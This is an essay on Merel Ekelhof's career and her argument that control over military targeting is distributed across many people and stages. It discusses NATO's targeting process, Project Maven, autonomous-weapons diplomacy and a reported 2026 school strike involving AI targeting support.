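# Merel Ekelhof: career and work on human control in military targeting

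## Merel Ekelhof's career and the debate over autonomous weapons

Merel Ekelhof is a Dutch lawyer who studies how armed forces choose and strike targets. She has worked on military AI for the United Nations, the Dutch defence organisation and the US Department of Defense. Her central claim is that many people, at many stages, exercise control over military force before anyone launches a weapon, so a debate about one operator and one machine leaves out most of that control.

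### The debate she entered

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had weapons that come close to this definition for decades. The Dutch navy has relied since the 1980s on the Goalkeeper, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and a Patriot air-defence battery can track a target, tell friend from foe and guide an attack with no human input. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* ("Robotisation of the army a real danger"), called such weapons automatic but not yet autonomous, because each does a bounded task in a bounded space by a fixed algorithm, and a person can still step in.

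Two years later, in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*, Ekelhof defined the thing differently. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, has on its website an article that quotes her wording: offensive weapon systems that, after activation, can select and disable targets without human control. "Offensive" leaves out the missile shields. "Without human control" causes more trouble, because on a literal reading it settles by definition the very thing in dispute. If a commander controls a weapon by choosing where and when to release it, is it still autonomous? (In the same article Esther Chavannes, an analyst at the think tank, also counted weapons that function on their own under human supervision.)

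The critics worried mostly about law and responsibility. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Struyk and Ekelhof doubted that a machine could tell a wounded soldier who wants to surrender from one still fighting. They added that no formula can settle whether killing one terrorist justifies the deaths of three children. They also thought that nobody could properly be held responsible for the result, because a programmer cannot foresee every decision in combat, a product-liability claim against the manufacturer is unlikely to succeed, and a commander does not have sufficient control over a robot that acts on its own.

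Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, promoted "meaningful human control" as the remedy. Under this standard, people must keep more than nominal control over weapons and attacks. The phrase spread faster than any explanation of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper, defines the principle as requiring that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions about lethal operations and so morally responsible for them. According to the paper, policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what that meant, and it borrows one from the philosophy of free will.

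Meanwhile, competing terms multiplied. The Pentagon had written in 2012 of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and others preferred "sufficient human control". Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the Red Cross's law blog, compared what the rival terms specified and found so many parallels that she considered most of the disputes marginal. Four years later, however, the Dutch government acknowledged in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), that states had neither an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system nor a consensus on meaningful human control. Both judgements could be right if states differ less over the purpose of control than over what they would give up by signing a text about it, and the diplomacy gives some support to that reading.

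The debate began in the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report calling for a worldwide moratorium on developing, making and using autonomous weapons. Struyk and Ekelhof counted 24 states and three regional organisations that responded with interest and concern. Only the United Kingdom said it opposed an outright ban. In 2014 governments took the subject to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Campaigners had reason to like the venue, because a 1995 CCW protocol had pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text.

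After more than twelve years of talks, the parties agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to continue discussing new rules for two more years. They undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so, but the parties agreed only to more discussions.

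Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to leave the CCW for a process without a veto, like those that produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. No further decision had followed by early December 2026.

### From campaign intern to NATO targeteer

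Ekelhof entered the debate on the campaigners' side. In November 2013 she was a master's student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and an intern at IKV Pax Christi, the Dutch peace organisation now called PAX, which had helped to found the Stop Killer Robots campaign that year. Her co-author, Miriam Struyk, worked for PAX and sat on the campaign's board. Their article opposes arming robots and ends with the hope that nobody will ever develop autonomous weapons, let alone use them.

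But it already contains the question that would occupy her for the next six years: what is meaningful human control? Struyk and Ekelhof began to answer it by arguing that an operator needs enough information to form an adequate picture of the target area and of an attack's likely effects, and that control has to amount to more than pressing a button when a light comes on. They had in mind weapons that give the operator a few seconds to veto an attack, but they were just as unimpressed by systems in which the human role is to program an area of operation beforehand. Ekelhof's later work gives much more weight to decisions made beforehand.

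She also did internships with the Dutch air force and the Dutch defence academy, and completed an LLM (a master's degree in law) in the law and politics of international security at VU. The 2015 *Militaire Spectator* article places her doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam. ICRC's *Merel Ekelhof*, her author page on the Red Cross blog, lists her at VU, where she was also a research fellow of the Centre for the Politics of Transnational Law. It is not clear when or why she moved.

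Dutch lawyers were by then already approaching autonomous weapons through the military targeting process, the cycle in which armed forces set objectives, choose targets, match means to them, strike and assess the result. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) concluded that a state could in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided it followed steps like those in NATO's doctrine and humans kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons. Roorda thanked Ekelhof for her comments, along with the military lawyers Terry Gill and Paul Ducheine. In October 2015 AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and on international law, published a joint report on autonomous weapons with a section on meaningful human control during targeting. The committee held that such control exists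 where people follow the targeting process and make informed, conscious choices about a weapon's use, with adequate information about the target, the weapon and the setting. Wouter Werner, who later supervised Ekelhof's thesis, was a member of the committee.

People around Ekelhof were already discussing the idea of looking for human control in the targeting process, so she did not invent it. She could add a close view of how targeting works in practice, but she needed the armed forces to give her access.

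The ministers of foreign affairs and of defence had requested the 2015 report. Their ministries also commissioned her doctoral research on how increasingly autonomous technology affects military decision-making, and she advised the Dutch government on autonomous weapons. She did fieldwork, took part in targeting exercises and passed courses on targeting and weapons law. She also qualified as a NATO targeteer, a specialist in developing targets. Her certificate, which few academic lawyers hold, came from a Joint Force Air Component, a headquarters that plans and directs air campaigns. She was also a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict. The exact dates of the certificate and the Harvard stay could not be established, but both fall before the end of October 2020.

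Part of Ekelhof's audience was military well before she received her doctorate. In January 2018 she gave a talk at the Pentagon, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, on increasingly autonomous capabilities in the targeting process (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Presentation at the US DoD Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD)*). The same year, the US Naval War College's journal published her best-known article, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), which argued that military targeting practices "should be the core of any analysis" of meaningful human control. VU awarded her the doctorate on 20 December 2019. Werner and Tanja Aalberts supervised her thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019). The title refers to her argument that many people share control over an attack.

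### UNIDIR and the defence ministries

She then worked at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva funded by voluntary contributions, as its lead researcher on AI and autonomy. In 2020 she published *Swarm Robotics*, a study of robot swarms, there with Giacomo Persi Paoli, who headed the institute's security and technology programme. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland funded the programme, according to the study's acknowledgements (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020). Persi Paoli had served for 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, then led work on science and technology in defence and security at the research organisation RAND Europe.

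From UNIDIR she went to the Dutch Defence Materiel Organisation, which buys and maintains the armed forces' equipment, as an AI innovation manager in its information-technology command. In September 2020 she joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central office for bringing AI into the US armed forces. The centre gives that date in its announcement (JAIC, 2020) and calls her its first foreign exchange officer, meaning an official lent by an allied government. Both job changes fell within about nine months of her doctorate, though the exact dates of the UNIDIR and Dutch posts could not be established. At the JAIC she worked on AI governance, ethics and international partnerships as part of the strategy and policy team.

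In 2022 the Pentagon created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and put the JAIC under it, according to GovCIO Media's *Industry Expert Craig Martell Tapped as New Pentagon AI Chief*. By November 2024 Ekelhof was a senior adviser in the CDAO's policy directorate, on secondment from the Dutch defence ministry, and worked on autonomous weapons, responsible AI and partnerships. This is according to the speakers' biographies that Placentino and Verlinden (2025) printed in *Humanity in War* with the proceedings of the Bruges Colloquium, a yearly conference on humanitarian law where she spoke about AI tools that support military decisions. Her biography also lists her as a member of a NATO advisory board for unmanned naval systems.

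The most recent records of Ekelhof come from her second advisory role, on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The Ministry set up the panel in 2021 to advise on and challenge its AI policy, but gave it no decision-making power. Ekelhof attended on 1 March of that year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) minutes. In its membership list for January 2024, the Ministry of Defence (2024) still gave her office as the JAIC, apparently out of habit. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for February list her as foreign exchange officer at the CDAO, and the Ministry used the same words for the meeting of 3 December 2025. "Senior adviser" and "exchange officer" are probably two names for one posting. It is unclear whether she still holds it a year later.

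She attends that panel in a personal capacity. Another member is Richard Moyes, the co-founder of Article 36, whose phrase she has spent much of her career trying to define. The 2025 minutes do not attribute discussion points to individual members, so what either of them says there is mostly unknown.

The Dutch government was involved in nearly every stage of Ekelhof's career. It commissioned her thesis, took her advice, helped fund the UNIDIR programme, employed her and then lent her to Washington. She got access in return, and she probably could not have done the work without it, because outsiders do not normally sit in on targeting exercises. Much of the diplomatic debate has lacked any close description of what targeteers do.

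Ekelhof may have lost some distance from her subject. A researcher who learns targeting from the people who run it can come to see it as they do, as an orderly procedure with a lawyer at hand, when the same procedure may look different under time pressure or in a less scrupulous army. Defence ministries also have reason to like her central claim, because it locates human control in arrangements they already have, and her host since 2020 has been the defence department of a government that opposes binding rules. These are reasons to check her account of the process against other people's, but they are not evidence that her claim is wrong, and nothing on record suggests that a sponsor shaped her conclusions. The 2013 article also makes it harder to attribute her findings simply to her patrons, since she was already asking what meaningful control consists of while she worked for people who wanted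 the weapons banned.

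## The targeting process and the AI tools used in it

Ekelhof's work on targeting grew out of her criticism of the language used to debate autonomous weapons. In *Complications of a Common Language*, Ekelhof (2017) examined the main terms in the usual definition of an autonomous weapon ("autonomy", "target selection and attack", "human intervention") and found that people used them to mean different things. She did not propose a better definition and doubted that a workable one existed. She intended the article as a guide for people joining the debate.

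Confusion over the word "targeting" mattered a great deal for Ekelhof's next work. People in the international debate usually used it to mean target recognition, or whether a weapon can tell a combatant from a civilian. To a military planner, targeting includes months of work before anyone launches a weapon. A diplomat and an officer can therefore disagree about whether machines should do targeting while talking about two different activities.

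CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, had also noticed the confusion, reporting from early talks that "autonomous robot" could bring to mind anything from a Roomba vacuum cleaner to the Terminator. Acheson (2016) wrote in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons* that some delegations were perhaps choosing definitions so futuristic that no weapon they might develop would ever meet them. If so, a clearer account helps only a little, because those delegations benefit from the vagueness.

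Briefings still mix up "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous", according to *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, from INSS at the US National Defense University. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found no agreement on what selecting a target involves. For example, an operator might tell a weapon to look for a certain type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon might then find one. If "selection" covers both steps, the machine did only part of the selecting. If it covers only the second, the definition leaves out the operator's contribution.

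### Fieldwork among targeteers

For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof took part in targeting courses, conferences and wargames, and observed exercises and simulations, to find out what the officers meant. She also talked to more than fifty practitioners, formally or informally, including targeteers, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. NATO's targeting doctrine is partly public, but its drafters warn that applying it takes judgement, so she thought reciting it would explain little about what people do.

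This kind of access has drawbacks. The Dutch defence ministry cleared the information in the article for release. Most of her interviewees are anonymous. Readers can ask her for an overview of the command centres and offices she consulted, but they can't check what a particular officer said. The most prominent source she names, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, was in charge of finding the technology for the AI project she uses as her main example.

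Her sample is also Western, and her examples are mostly American. She explains that European states had not matched US investment and that she lacked reliable sources on China and Russia. She excludes weapons used in self-defence, such as Patriot batteries, because shooting down an incoming missile does not involve an elaborate planning process. She concentrates on deliberate targeting, meaning strikes planned in advance. Dynamic targeting, for targets found too late for the full cycle, follows the same steps in compressed form, and she left its particular problems for later. That is a real gap, since one would expect planning to be thinnest in hurried cases.

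### The six phases

The process begins with politics. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, decides to intervene, sets broad goals and approves categories of target, such as air defences or military supplies. Six phases follow:

1. The joint force commander turns the political goals into military objectives and tasks, including limits on collateral damage.
2. Staff develop individual targets within the approved categories and produce a prioritised list.
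3. Planners work out which means, lethal or non-lethal, would have the desired effect on each target, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to land, air, maritime or special operations forces.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out. This is the first point at which anyone fires a weapon, and the debate on autonomous weapons is mostly about this phase.
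6. Staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the results feed back into the first phase.

In practice the phases overlap and people move back and forth between them. Ekelhof relied on the 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*. A 2021 edition has since replaced it, but according to Sari, the process still has six phases and staff still narrow a pool of candidate targets step by step.

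Roorda, whom Ekelhof cites, had already used these phases in 2015 to discuss autonomous weapons. He defined the "central decision" as the point after which people can no longer influence the violence that follows. A sniper makes that decision by pulling the trigger, but for a machine sent out to find and destroy enemy tanks, it comes at launch, which may be well before the machine fires. The person deciding must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful, given the situation, the weapon and what might change in the meantime. The weapon itself need not be able to judge proportionality, because planners can restrict it to a place and time where the risk is acceptable.

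Sari's analysis raises a problem for the tank example. Attackers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and he argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. If the machine selects the particular tank after launch, nobody can have fully met the duty at launch.

A second weakness in Roorda's reassurance is that it depends on people doing the planning. In a footnote, he considered the possibility of machines taking over the whole targeting process and called it very disturbing but fortunately very unrealistic. Three years later, Ekelhof was writing about software that would take over parts of that process.

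### How a target gets onto the list

She concentrated on the second phase, target development, which has five steps that in practice run together.

The targeting process starts with analysis of a whole system, such as an enemy's air defences. Targeteers study how its parts depend on one another and where a strike would have the effect the commander wants. Ekelhof's example is an oil refinery. Bombing it at the wrong point may start a fire that endangers the population and damages the plant beyond repair, and the attacker may have to pay for the damage ("you buy what you break", as one targeteer told her). Disabling it by non-lethal means requires somebody who knows refineries and somebody who knows non-lethal targeting, and NATO is short of people who know non-lethal targeting.

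This analysis can take many months, so it should begin in peacetime. But studying how best to attack a country is politically awkward when there is no conflict with it, which is partly why forces can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Ekelhof reports that this happened to NATO members in the Balkans in the late 1990s, over Libya in 2011, and again when they began fighting Islamic State.

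The next step is vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the target does what they think it does. They have to keep checking because the facts change. For example, insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later the command centre may have moved and local people may have returned. Ekelhof warns against treating vetting as a formality, since a failure to vet can lead to attacks on the wrong target and violations of the law.

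In validation, staff ask whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and what would happen if they left it alone. They also coordinate with other operations, partly to avoid hitting their own side. The land, air, maritime and special operations commands then nominate validated targets for a joint list. Targets on that list will not necessarily be attacked.

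In the last step, prioritisation, working groups review the targets repeatedly. A board that includes legal and political advisers then discusses them with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one. The approved list also contains a proposed means of attack and any restrictions.

### Why she looked beyond the weapon

In 2016 the Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" for selecting and attacking targets, the weapon functions that people most want humans to control. Ekelhof objects that, in the process just described, people have already selected the target several times before a unit launches a weapon, and none of those selections required a weapon. She therefore extended the term to earlier decisions. In a book on autonomous weapons and international norms, Bode and Huelss cite her as one source for a list of critical functions that includes identification, tracking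 and prioritisation.

(The order is a bit messier than "first the target, then the weapon". The approved list already proposes a means, and Roorda noted that when weapons are scarce, planners quite often pick targets to suit what they have. But Ekelhof's argument needs only that people choose what to hit before they use anything to hit it.)

If selection happens during target development, the software used at that stage affects who gets attacked. It can filter out data before an analyst sees it, or attach labels such as "weapon" or "hostile intent". Some software could go further and suggest targets for a person to approve or refuse. Ekelhof compared such tools with automating the decisions that directly release a weapon, and wrote that the tools "can be just as influential, potentially even more so".

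Ekelhof's claim is about structure. She had no case in which software had changed a target list, since the relevant tools were only just being introduced in 2018. Her nearest evidence is research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which used operational data from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process of an attack, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft. This is a good reason to look beyond the weapon, but it isn't evidence about AI.

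Ekelhof also concluded that the debate should be about autonomous targeting *instead of* autonomous weapons, which is a stronger claim than she needed. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons on legal grounds. A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends information for people but does not use force, so a person makes at least one decision between its output and an attack. An autonomous weapon applies force directly, and the law on weapons covers it. Someone could accept everything Ekelhof wrote about target lists and still want separate rules for the weapons. She conceded part of this in a note, writing that the UN talks' focus on weapons makes sense because they take place under a convention on weapons, and that the other technologies need a different approach.

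### Project Maven

Her main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. The project's first task was to automate the processing of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, for instance by having software identify and label relevant activity.

The case for doing so was that one video feed from one drone kept at least three technicians busy, staff could process only 10 to 15 percent of the material, and analysts spent 80 percent of their time on routine tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Ekelhof took the first two figures from Shanahan and the third from a press report on the project. The figures are believable, but they come largely from the project itself.

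The article also includes an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. This figure calls for more caution because it comes from one interviewee, who worked in intelligence at the Pentagon. Ekelhof did not vouch for the percentage, but used it to make the looser point that intelligence work is often decisive in targeting, although people usually describe it as support.

One possible next step Shanahan listed was automating the analysis of whole target systems, the slow work in the refinery example. As far as Ekelhof could tell, no armed force was using software for that at the time, but she expected demand for it soon because NATO could not hire enough targeteers.

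Ekelhof thought AI tools could either strengthen or weaken human control. Software might find connections in the data that people miss, and commanders who understand a situation better have more control over what they do in it. But each step in the targeting process limits the next. An officer who approves a strike works with what earlier people and programs have passed on, and may trust the programs too much or too little. Responsibility could shift to superiors or software developers, or end up with nobody. She warned that if armed forces adopted the tools without thinking through these effects, they could cause an "unacceptable loss of human control". She added that in a major war states might well abandon any limits they had set themselves.

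She did not say how much loss is unacceptable or how to measure it. A defence ministry can therefore use the article to decide what to examine, but not to determine whether a given tool has passed the test.

### From forecast to daily use

By November 2024, when Ekelhof spoke at the Bruges Colloquium, armed forces were using AI decision-support systems in ongoing wars, particularly to plan targets. Her talk followed an operation from the political decision to the assessment after a strike. At each level she asked what happens, how people apply humanitarian law, and where an AI system might be used. For example, software could help political leaders interpret troop movements. It could also help planners draw up no-strike lists and track normal patterns of life in an area. During an attack, it could warn that civilians had entered the target area.

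The talk goes beyond the 2018 article in discussing who applies the law. Many of the people involved are not lawyers and may not think of themselves as applying law. They follow a procedure, such as positively identifying a target before attacking it, which helps put the legal rule into effect. Ekelhof cautioned that following the procedure is not the same as complying with the rule.

Ekelhof also named poor integration as a major risk, alongside under-tested tools. A program that performs well can still produce bad results if its users lack training or if it is poorly integrated into their work. Because these systems run "somewhat invisibly" in the background, people may not know which decisions the systems have influenced. She therefore wanted armed forces to map where they use these systems in the targeting process. She gave no real cases, and the organisers had asked participants not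 to discuss specific conflicts.

Her chapter *AI is changing the battlefield, but perhaps not how you think*, in the *Research handbook on warfare and artificial intelligence* edited by Geiß and Lahmann (2024), takes up the same subject. It examines how armed forces put targeting law into practice as they use more AI. Sari cites it for its descriptions of Maven and of Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril that combines data from many sensors. His own survey of current practice supports much of her 2018 forecast. AI tools are now used at every stage of target selection, though none automates the whole process. Some inform a decision that the operator still has to make, while others may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

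### The Minab school strike

The 2026 war in Iran is a harder test of Ekelhof's argument, though she did not make the comparison herself. By then Maven had grown from a video-labelling project into a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

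On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

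Much of the public explanation comes from one Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology"), relays it for Ukrainian readers, and Erfan and EconoTimes also draw on it, so their reports do not independently confirm it. In Bloomberg's account, outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed, and Maven recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, simplifies this account. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

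If Bloomberg's account is broadly right, it fits Ekelhof's argument well. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer in March described the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But none of these reports describes the missiles as choosing the school themselves. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he was right, a rule requiring human approval of every strike would not have saved anyone in Minab. The reported failure came earlier, in target development, and vetting is meant to catch outdated intelligence.

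The evidence is much weaker for Ekelhof's bolder claim, that software of this kind can matter as much as an autonomous weapon. Old imagery misleads human analysts too, and the staffing cuts may have removed the people who would have noticed. Determining what Maven contributed would require knowing whether the same staff, with more time and without its recommendation, would have rejected the site. Maven may have sped up a mistake already in the files, or its recommendation may have led analysts to trust old data more than they otherwise would have. Only the second would show software distorting human judgement in the way she feared.

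The Pentagon's findings might settle this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that it had not released the results by 26 November. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Whether the AI helps will depend a lot on whether it has newer images than the analysts did.

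## Distributed control over an attack

Ekelhof's work on target lists left open how much control remains with the person who finally releases the weapon. She took up this question in an August 2018 post on the Red Cross's law blog, and then in a journal article. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof 2019) argued that meaningful human control was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role in using weapons. Her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, followed in December 2019 and lists "division of labor" among its keywords.

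People who wanted to keep human control over weapons assumed that humans already had it. In the blog post, Ekelhof tested that assumption on a strike that was clearly not autonomous, with a pilot in the cockpit. The pilot should have meaningful control over the weapon if anyone does today.

### A night strike by an F-16

Ekelhof describes a typical mission, not a specific real one, in which an F-16 attacks a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS. The case draws mostly on interviews because few people have written about what aircrews do. Staff planned the strike in advance, but the situation around the target can still change, so the pilot follows the steps crews use for targets found at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

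Before take-off, the pilot receives a package of information that other people have prepared. It describes the compound, gives its coordinates and the aim points, and recommends which weapons to use and how many. It also includes a forecast of thick cloud and heavy rain, and an estimate that harm to civilians will be low if the crew applies certain precautions.

To "find" the target, the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it. The coordinates are already in the system, so this is mostly navigation. "Fix" normally means using the sensors to confirm the target. On this night the pilot will probably not see the compound, and relies on the aircraft, the bomb's guidance and the staff who validated the target. There is almost nothing to "track", since the compound does not move.

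The "target" step requires someone to consider the law, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done so. The pilot loads the coordinates, along with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should hit. When the danger to civilians is low, commanders often let a pilot strike without calling in for approval, though by then other people have left the pilot very little to decide.

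To "engage", the pilot waits for a computer to suggest the best moment, then presses the release switch ("pickles"). The bomb then guides itself. At the "assess" step, the pilot can often report only that the bombs hit, and others have to determine the effects. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or do any legal analysis at any step.

This result depends heavily on the weather. On a clear night, a pilot who had to find the compound by eye and hold a laser on it might notice that something was wrong. Ekelhof presents the strike as one example of several, and says that a pilot's part in keeping an attack lawful can be very different when a target turns up at short notice. But pilots on those missions don't necessarily know more. They may get only the information they need to hit the target, and sometimes they don't know what kind of target it is.

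### The argument

Ekelhof does not number her premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Control over an attack lies in the decisions that settle what it hits, by what means and at what cost to civilians.
2. Many people make those decisions, at different stages.
3. A pilot on a routine strike may fail a strict test of meaningful human control.
4. So the question should be how the military organisation keeps control over critical targeting decisions, and not whether the operator controls the weapon.

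Ekelhof uses the term "distributed control" for control spread across many individuals, "and sometimes technologies", in different phases of targeting. She argues that an attack does not usually depend on one ultimate decision made at the moment somebody pulls the trigger.

The "may" in the third premise is deliberate. One can say that a pilot who releases a weapon on a computer's cue is not making an informed and conscious decision. One can also say that the pilot, at least if well briefed, knows the target and expects a particular effect from a particular weapon. Ekelhof finds this dispute tempting but leaves it unresolved, because the pilot is one part of a larger system either way.

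She also concedes that meaningful human control could still set the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, if people applying it take into account how control is distributed. An inspector could then use the distribution of control to decide which offices to visit, but would still need some version of the older standard, which Ekelhof does not supply, to judge whether the control there is good enough.

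She thought new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. She did not explain how, but states might, for example, define human control as a person pressing a switch, and so approve attacks in which all the earlier work was careless.

### Objections and replies

The compound is an easy case for the claim that control lies in earlier decisions, because people chose it and it was not going to move. A loitering munition is a harder case. It is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, then crashes into it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, points out that its precise target is unclear at launch. The anti-personnel models she and a colleague examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

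Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), had already made this point against the Dutch government, which held that commanders could exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They accepted that this might work for targets that planners know about in advance, but found it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. Their *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school.

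Ekelhof's premise leads to the right conclusion about the Harpy. Whoever launches it has not settled exactly what it will hit, so by her account the planners have less control than the planners of the F-16 strike. The objection, which was not written about Ekelhof, applies to anyone who treats the F-16 as a model for such weapons. But she gives no rule for how specific the earlier decision has to be, so it is unclear whether "any radar in this valley before dawn" is specific enough.

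Article 36 (2016), the campaign group that coined "meaningful human control", wanted a human to make a legal judgement about each individual attack, at the most local level. It worried that autonomy would broaden the concept of "an attack" until one judgement covered a whole operation. It argued that, in equally complex settings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control. It did not specify where the limit lies, and it thought that existing law did not specify this either.

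Armed forces have sometimes chosen to limit a weapon's autonomy. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for targets on its own inside a "kill box" that an operator had marked out. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, that mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target by laser. The air force wanted a person to make this final choice even though planners and lawyers were involved at every earlier stage.

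In 2013 Ekelhof worried that nobody would answer for what an autonomous weapon did. Dividing control among many people could have the same result. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls this the "many hands problem". Amoroso and Tamburrini add that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, perhaps nobody involved had the intent or knowledge required for a conviction.

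The F-16 strike could end the same way with no autonomous weapon involved. Suppose the compound was a school, and the pilot trusted the briefing, the commander trusted the vetting, and an analyst trusted an old photograph. The reported causes of the Minab strike look similar. The problem existed before Ekelhof described it, and a record of who decided what would help an investigator. The law also places less emphasis on the trigger than the public debate does, since the treaty rule on precautions, as Article 36 quotes it, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that collective responsibility could help to close the gap. Still, knowing who took part in a decision does not settle how much blame each person bears, and distributed control offers no way to divide it.

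The strongest objection concerns the pilot. Article 36 started from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof quotes this line, and her pilot nearly fits it. She infers that the test is applied to the wrong person. But one could just as well infer that something is wrong with the strike, because a description of what armed forces do cannot by itself show that a standard they fail is a bad one.

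Bode's research gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. She argues that states have been lowering the standard for human control for decades without deciding to. In air defence, designers turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who may have a couple of seconds to authorise an attack. She says the resulting difficulties contributed to failures that brought down civilian airliners and killed friendly troops. States kept using such systems, and a reduced human role came to seem appropriate. Bode wants policymakers to choose the standard openly instead of inheriting it from practice. She cites Ekelhof without responding to her argument, but by Bode's reasoning, calling the F-16 strike routine does not defend it.

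A decent reply is that the F-16 pilot's ignorance matters less because a commander and lawyers had time to examine that specific compound, whereas an air-defence operator with two seconds to decide may be the only person judging the target. Article 36 accepted that the relevant information may come from a wider system, as long as it comes together at some point in one informed judgement. The commander's approval looks like such a judgement.

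The reply is weakest on timing. Article 36 added that information becomes outdated and that attackers need to be able to cancel an attack when circumstances change. If families took shelter in the compound after the last check, the pilot, flying in or above the clouds, would not notice. Someone else might, but Ekelhof's example does not include such a person.

Heather Roff objects to the conclusion itself. She worked on the concept of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36 from 2014. In *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she insists that the concept always meant processes and rules that people create and govern. It never meant physical control of a weapon, which nobody has had after release, from slings and longbows to nuclear weapons. Her 2016 briefing paper with Moyes placed control at three levels: before, during and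 after war. Roff does not mention Ekelhof, but if she is right, the people who developed the concept were already asking Ekelhof's better question.

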